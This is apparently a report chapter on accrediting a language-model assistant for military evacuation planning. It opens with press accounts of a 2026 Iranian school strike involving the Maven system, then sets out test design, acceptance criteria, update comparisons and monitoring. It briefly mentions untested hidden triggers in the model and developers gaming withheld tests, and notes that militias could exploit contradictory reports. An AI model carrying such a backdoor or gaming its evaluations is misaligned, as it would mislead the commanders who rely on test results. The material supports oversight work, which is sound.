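On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one of them was American. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 175 or more people had died. Later counts are somewhat lower. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of at least 123 children.

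US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The software company Palantir makes this targeting platform, which included Anthropic's Claude at the time, as The Decoder notes.

The rest comes from officials speaking to the press about an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan, Bloomberg lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, summarises the American reports in more detail. The United States had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was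 not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

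Other accounts give AI a smaller role. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from old information. Those people would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. These accounts are compatible with the later ones if the main fault was an old database entry and reliance on Maven was one reason nobody questioned it.

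The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so how much each of these causes contributed remains unknown. In March, Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had been involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports, citing CNN, that a separate review of the intelligence was delayed.

The strike is poor evidence about any language model's error rate. It is better evidence against relying on a human check alone, since Amodei says a person made the final decision. Defenders of that check could fairly reply that the only one known to have noticed the school in time was also a person. If press reports are right, some staff believed the software was performing a check that its maker says was not one of its functions. Better accuracy on Maven's actual tasks would not have corrected that belief.

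The evacuation officers could easily make the same mistake. Their assistant will accept a three-year-old entry in the register of piers, but because it refuses situation reports more than 24 hours old, they may assume that it rejects all old information. Before the trial, each officer should write down which checks they think the assistant makes, and the testers should compare the answers with its configuration record. In one session, the testers could also leave an old entry in the register, contradict it in one of the 40 reports, and count how many teams notice. If few do, the developers could print the source's date next to every fact in the draft.

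## Deciding, recording and renewing the accreditation

The headquarters now has test results for its evacuation assistant and for the officers who will use it. Somebody has to decide whether those results are good enough, record the decision and its limits, and set the date when it lapses. That date matters more for a commercial language model, which may have a successor within months, than for a missile simulation that stays the same for years.

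### Four documents and a minimum record

Military Standard 3022, the Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008), provides templates for four documents. The accreditation plan sets the acceptance criteria and the method and resources for judging whether the model meets them. The V&V plan lists the verification and validation tasks that will produce the evidence those criteria require. The V&V report gives the results, the model's assumptions, limitations and risks, and any unresolved problems. The accreditation report summarises the evidence for the official who decides whether to accredit the model.

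For the evacuation assistant, the 5% limit on critical errors belongs in the accreditation plan, and the seven-row design with its 126 scenarios belongs in the V&V plan. Different people usually write the two plans at different times, which helps to prevent manipulation. Once the accreditation plan is on file, nobody can change the limit unnoticed.

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 recommends these templates and sets a minimum record that every accreditation must contain. The record covers:

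- who did the work and when, the version they examined, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, and the sources and dates of the data
- what the testers did and found, including limitations, risks and assumptions
- how the accreditation authority assessed the results, who that authority was, and what it decided

Most of the minimum record suits a language model well. For example, a later reader could tell from the date of each data source which edition of the bridge register the testers used. But the record includes neither an expiry date nor a list of events that would end the approval, so the headquarters has to add both.

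### Accept, limit, ask for more or refuse

The accreditation authority can accept the assistant for the stated use, accept it with extra limits, ask for changes or more evidence, or refuse it. The Department of Defense's 2001 guide to VV&A lists five options because it separates asking for more evidence from asking for changes to the model.

Full acceptance would let the twelve officers use the assistant for everything in the statement of intended use. The authority cannot justify that, because the officers caught only 6 of 20 planted errors in the trial when they had 45 minutes. Accepting the assistant with a minimum checking time is more sensible. The authority might refuse accreditation if officers made worse plans with the assistant than without it, and the cell would then draft by hand.

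Asking for more evidence is reasonable when the tests left a question open, such as how the assistant handles reports in a second language, but it is a poor response to a failed test. Suppose the assistant makes three critical errors in 126 scenarios, one more than the limit, and the authority orders 27 more scenarios and will accept the assistant if it makes no critical errors in them. An assistant with a true error rate of exactly 5% would have had a 4.6% chance of passing the original test. The extra scenarios raise that chance to 6.4%, and each further round would raise it again.

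The U.S. Air Force's *Verification, Validation and Accreditation (VV&A)* (2020), which has more detailed rules than the Department's instruction, allows only full accreditation, limited accreditation or none. It lists a need for more information or changes as a reason for limited accreditation. An official could read that as permission to start using a model before the missing evidence arrives. For the evacuation assistant, the headquarters should decide "not yet" if evidence on any listed criterion is missing.

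The Air Force rules also allow a shortcut that is dangerous when applied to language models. For an existing model that needs no changes, face validation is enough in most cases, in which knowledgeable people look at the output and judge whether it seems right. An engineer would probably notice a simulated missile that climbs to 300 kilometres, but a language model's bad plans read much like its good ones, so reviewers would pass nearly everything.

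### A one-page accreditation report

The report below uses the test results from earlier steps and fills the remaining gaps with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Evacuation assistant, in the configuration recorded on 11 January 2027 |
| Use | Drafting three initial options for moving up to 20,000 civilians out of one named city within 72 hours, as set out in the statement of intended use |
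| Decision | Accepted with limits |
| Critical errors | 2 in 126 new scenarios. The upper 95% confidence limit is 4.9%, against a maximum of 5% |
| Usefulness | Planners found an option worth developing in 118 of 126 runs (94%), against a minimum of 90% |
| Officers | Caught 14 of 20 planted errors in two hours and 6 of 20 in 45 minutes. In the two-hour sessions, 3 of 40 final plans made with the assistant contained a critical error, against 5 of 40 made by hand |
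| Limits | Twelve trained officers, with at least two hours for each planning cycle. A person has written or checked every report. Two officers draft one option by hand before they see the assistant's |
| Known weaknesses | Both critical errors came from contradictions in bundles of 40 reports. The assistant rarely proposes the river |
| Not tested | Chemical leaks, jammed radios, hijacked accounts, hidden triggers in the model |
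| Remaining risk | At the measured rates, a critical error gets past the officers' checks about once in 12 evacuations. At the upper limit for drafts, it does so about once in four |
| Stopping rule | The chief planner stops use at once if an untested condition arises, after a second critical error in one evacuation, or if an invented fact reaches an order |
| Expiry | 31 July 2027, or earlier if the configuration or the use changes |
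| Authority | The commander. The testers' full report is attached |

A commander with only a minute should read the remaining risk, which is the chance that an error gets past the officers during a three-day evacuation. If 1.6% of the assistant's drafts contain an error and officers catch 70% of them, that happens in about one evacuation in 12 (0.016 × 0.3 × 18 drafts ≈ 0.09). If the error rate is 5% and officers catch only 46%, the bottom of the range that the trial allows, it happens in about one evacuation in two. Some of those errors would be harmless or come to light during detailed planning, but the commander should know that the risk he is accepting is greater than 5%.

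For simulations used in operational tests, Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 similarly requires the report to explain how much the uncertainty matters for the intended use. It also requires protection for any report that reveals a weakness an enemy could exploit. This report reveals such a weakness, since a militia that read it would learn to send contradictory reports.

### What an assurance case would add

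The report lists results but leaves the reader to work out why they justify the decision. An assurance case spells that out. It is a structured argument that starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims and ties each of those to evidence. Here the main claim might be that the cell can plan with the assistant at least as safely as without it. That depends on four others:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
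|---|---|---|
| The cell is running the system that the testers tested | Checksums and logs | The supplier may run the model on its own servers |
| Its drafts rarely contain critical errors | 126 scenarios | The writers invented all of them |
| Officers catch most of the errors that remain | The trial with planted errors | Planted errors keep people alert |
| The cell stops using it in untested conditions | The chief planner's list | The list covers only dangers somebody thought of |

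Laying out the argument this way shows that it is weakest at the last claim, which rests on a checklist. The accreditation report contains the same facts, but a reader could easily focus on the 126 scenarios because they produced the most numbers. The case also helps the headquarters see which tests to repeat when something changes. For example, a new edition of the bridge register undermines the second claim but leaves the evidence for the third mostly intact.

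People may write an assurance case to defend a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The headquarters should ask somebody outside the project to challenge each claim before the commander reads the case. A two-page case would probably be enough for one assistant.

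### Who should decide

The Air Force defines the accreditation authority as the person accountable for the decisions or actions that rest on the model. This is usually a general or a senior civilian, who may delegate the role to a lieutenant colonel or the civilian equivalent. On this principle, the commander should decide whether to accredit the evacuation assistant, since he will be accountable for the buses. A tester can measure the assistant's error rate, but the commander knows the consequences of the alternative and can better judge whether saving three hours is worth the risk while a city is under fire.

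One objection to letting the user decide is that he probably asked for the assistant and may have promised it to his own superior. Operational test agencies accredit the simulations they use in their tests, but this is also a case of the user deciding, so it isn't a precedent for giving the decision to an independent body instead. A test agency is independent because it doesn't run the weapon's programme, whose managers want the weapon to pass.

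A central office could make accreditation decisions more consistently, and Section 1533 will create functional leads for AI in each area of work. But these leads would be far from the evacuation and could not read the evidence for every headquarters that wanted a planning tool. They would be more useful writing shared scenarios and deciding which criteria a commander may not relax.

It is probably best for the commander to sign the accreditation and for people outside his command to produce the evidence. The Air Force lets one person fill several roles, and asks only that, resources permitting, the person who verifies and validates a model should not also assess it for accreditation. For a use that could kill hundreds of people, the headquarters should require different people to do these two jobs and bar the supplier from both. If the commander accepts the assistant against the testers'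 advice, he should write down his reasons and send them, with the testers' written advice, to the next headquarters up.

### Fewer independent testers

All this assumes that independent testers are available. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office went from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) puts the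 expected saving at $300 million a year.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, replied that the office might no longer be able to oversee operational testing of every major weapons programme, which the law does require. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025) adds that the order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had supplied expertise its own staff lacked. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, a missile defence project, had helped to trigger the cuts, though the sources are anonymous and so are weak evidence of a motive.

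The effects are better documented. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, so the Department was partly right. It also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as a result, weapons were reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter citing a USNI News report of an 80% cut to the testing office's budget. The same month, the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons test reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

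The office would not have tested a headquarters' planning assistant in any case, but it still has to extend Manual 5000.101 to generative AI. With half the staff, it is less likely to do so soon, so each headquarters will have to work out its own procedures for longer.

Two months before the cuts, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published *Safe and Effective* (2025), which makes recommendations on testing military AI. It proposes that the Department give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. It recommends that programme offices agree performance measures with testers and operators early and revise them as plans change, and that contracts require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI so that testers don't miss any. It also recommends that the offices responsible for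 AI ethics policy turn principles such as equitability into something testers can measure, and that safety rules for tests recognise the lower risk to life when nobody is on board.

Most of this would help a smaller workforce do more, but none of it replaces the people. The safety rules cover drones and other machines, so they don't apply to an assistant that writes drafts. Shared tools, especially an accredited traffic simulation, would help the headquarters a good deal. A central library could release such tools freely but would have to keep its test scenarios secret from developers.

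*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Shanahan, the Department's first AI chief, warned at the launch of the CNAS report that competition with China could put pressure on testing. He said inadequately tested systems would then fail in battle, where the enemy would also be trying to defeat them. Inside Defense reported that the test office had found no range ready to test AI or fully autonomous systems realistically. The evacuation assistant needs scenario writers, reviewers and 60 officers for four days rather than a range. A busy command may find those 240 officer-days harder to get than money.

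### Changes that end the approval

The Air Force says accreditation allows a model's use for a particular application or period of time. If the model changes but the use stays similar, the testers verify and validate the changes. This works for a missile simulation, because an engineer who corrects 40 lines of the drag calculation can test those lines and whatever depends on them.

A new version of a language model has no such 40 lines. The 2001 guide calls a modification major if it replaces or adds at least 30% of the code. Retraining may leave the code untouched and change nearly every weight, so the guide's measure would miss the change completely. The supplier's description of an update as minor isn't much better. The headquarters should decide by the kind of change:

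| Change | Effect on the approval | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, number format or supplier | Does not cover the new system. The old one stays approved until it expires | 126 new scenarios, an update test and a short officers' trial |
| Reworded instructions or a new search method | Does not cover the new system | An update test |
| New edition of the bridge register | Suspended | Searches with known answers, then an update test if any result has changed |
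| Untrained officers, or less than two hours | Outside the approval | Training, or a new officers' trial |
| Another city or kind of operation | Outside the approval | A new statement of intended use and new tests |

The approval can also go out of date when nobody has changed the system, because the reports it receives change. A militia may start sending false ones, or a new aid agency may use its own abbreviations. Testers call this data drift. Because the approval expires, someone has to check for it. The six-month term is a judgment, and a headquarters in a fast-changing war might choose three months.

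### Watching for trouble and switching it off

For the AI systems it covers, Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 requires a monitoring plan, criteria for retesting after fielding, and timely detection of data drift. Testers must also support the means to disengage a system or return to an earlier version. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also recommends continuous testing and runtime assurance, in which safeguards act while a system is running. The headquarters can borrow from both documents, although neither was written for planning assistants.

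Counting errors in real use is a slow way to detect a rise in the error rate. If the assistant makes critical errors in 1.6% of drafts, as it did in the test, the stopping rule of two errors in 18 drafts would trigger by chance in about 3% of evacuations. If the error rate had risen to 10%, the rule would still miss the increase almost half the time, even if reviewers later found every error.

The headquarters should therefore watch signs that appear sooner. It can use the logs to track how many reports arrive, how often they conflict, how many requests the filters refuse and how long officers spend on each draft. If the typical time per draft falls from 20 minutes to four, the 70% catch rate in the accreditation report no longer applies to the cell. Between evacuations, the headquarters could run a few new scenarios each month to check whether the assistant still behaves as it did in the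 tests.

An officer who finds a critical error should report it the same day, even if she corrected it before it did harm. The report should include the log entry, the draft, the source that contradicts it and a description of how far the error had spread. One person, preferably outside the cell, should decide whether the error reflects a known weakness or a new one. The supplier and every other headquarters that uses the same model should hear about it. Instruction 5000.61 already requires components to make their VV&A records available to one another, and incident reports could go in the same file.

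The chief planner must be able to withdraw the assistant from use at once, without a meeting. An administrator then blocks access so that nobody reopens it. Finding the plans that already rely on it is harder. If the fault is a misread bridge limit, somebody has to search the logs for every draft that used that bridge and warn anyone now driving towards it.

Returning to the previous version works only if the headquarters can still use it. Suppliers retire old models, so the contract should guarantee access to the accredited version, and to the one before it, until the approval expires. The officers must also keep practising drafting without the assistant, because after a year of drafting with it, a staff may find it more dangerous to switch it off in the middle of an evacuation than to leave it on.

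### New models every two months

Suppose the supplier releases a new version every two months. Writing 126 new scenarios takes one person 9 to 16 weeks, so the next version could arrive before testing of the previous one had begun. Writing new scenarios for all six versions a year would occupy one or two people full time. The goal in the January 2026 strategy of giving users new models within 30 days of release leaves even less time.

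Most of the delay comes from writing test scenarios, which can be done before the model exists. Manual 5000.101 already tells testers to let their withheld test data grow over time. Running 126 scenarios from a stock of unused ones takes hours. If a reviewer needs half an hour per draft, scoring the 126 drafts takes 63 hours, or less than a week for two people. A proper test of the assistant's error rate can then fit within the 30-day target. A full trial with 60 officers every two months is not realistic, so the headquarters would run a short one, with a few teams and planted errors, and save the full trial for major changes.

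The headquarters can also skip versions. The accredited assistant still works as well as it did before a better model came out, and an upgrade may add little for a task it already does well. Skipping a version has a serious drawback when that version fixes a security hole or a known weakness, such as the trouble with contradictory reports. While the accredited version stays in use, the new one can run in the background, drafting from the same reports without officers seeing its drafts. This allows a realistic comparison of the two versions at no risk to the evacuation.

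### Approving updates in advance

The FDA has faced the same problem with medical devices that contain AI. Its answer is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a plan with the device, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the results meet the stated criteria.

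For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. In the plan, the maker would state which images it will use, which it will hold back for testing, and how many fractures the new version must find. If the retrained software falls short, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Finding tumours as well would be a new use, so it would need a new application.

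The evacuation headquarters could use such a plan for changes it controls, such as a new edition of the bridge register or a reworded instruction, because it knows what will change and can say in advance how it will test it. The plan suits a new model from the supplier less well, because the headquarters could not accurately describe the change or assess its risks beforehand. The X-ray company retrains its own software and knows what it altered, whereas the headquarters receives a model in which everything may have changed, with a page of release notes.

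The commander could still approve the test in advance. He might agree that any new version from the same supplier may replace the old one if the rest of the configuration stays the same, the new version passes both the 5% test on new scenarios and an update test, and the officers in the short trial catch errors as often as before. His deputy could then sign for the update. This would save time on deciding but almost none on testing, which seems right. The commander should still decide on a different supplier, an extra tool or another city.

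### An update test on 300 scenarios

The 5% test cannot show whether a new version is worse than the old one. An assistant that made no errors in 126 scenarios and a successor that made two would both pass. To compare them, the testers need to run both versions on the same scenarios, chosen to be hard enough to produce more failures.

Suppose they have 300 such scenarios, which the developers have never seen. The accredited version makes a critical error in 30 of them, or 10%. This doesn't breach the 5% limit, because the scenarios are deliberately harder than those in the accreditation test. The new version gets 18 of those 30 right, but makes critical errors in 12 scenarios that the old one handled correctly. Its total is 24 critical errors, or 8%, which is 2 percentage points better overall.

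The testers set a margin beforehand. They will reject the new version unless they can be 95% confident that it is no more than 2 points worse. Only the 30 scenarios where the versions differ affect the comparison. With 18 fixed failures, 12 new ones and n scenarios:

improvement = (18 − 12) / 300 = 2.0 points

standard error = √(18 + 12 − (18 − 12)² / n) / n = √29.88 / 300 ≈ 1.8 points

lower limit = 2.0 − 1.645 × 1.8 ≈ −1.0 point

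The new version is probably no more than about 1 point worse than the old one, so it passes. If the testers had given each version a different set of 300 scenarios, the lower limit would have been about −1.8 points, and the new version would barely have passed.

If an update were only as good as the old version and the two disagreed on 30 scenarios, the update would pass the test only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 1,550 scenarios. A test of this size therefore passes updates that are clearly better but rejects many that are equally good, which is acceptable when the old version still works.

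Small losses can also add up. If five updates in a row each passed despite being 1 point worse than the version before, the last would be 5 points worse than the version the commander approved. The testers should therefore compare every update with the last version that went through the full accreditation tests. They should also replace some of the 300 scenarios each year, because developers who learn which versions passed will gradually learn which behavior scores well.

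Even if the new version passes, somebody still has to read the 12 new failures. The testers should first run each of those scenarios several times on both versions, since drafts vary and some of the failures may be due to chance. Suppose nine of them recur, and all nine involve reports that mix local time with Zulu time, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time. The new version treats every time as local, so its drafts send buses to meet ships that left three hours earlier.

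Only 25 of the 300 scenarios mix the two kinds of time, so the new version fails at least 36% of those. These failures barely affect its average score. But in an evacuation by sea with an allied navy, every bundle of reports might mix the two, and the new version, though better on average, would then do much worse than the old one. The developers could have ordinary software convert all the times to one kind before the model reads them, and the testers would then need new scenarios to check the repair. Until the repair passes, the cell should keep using the old version.
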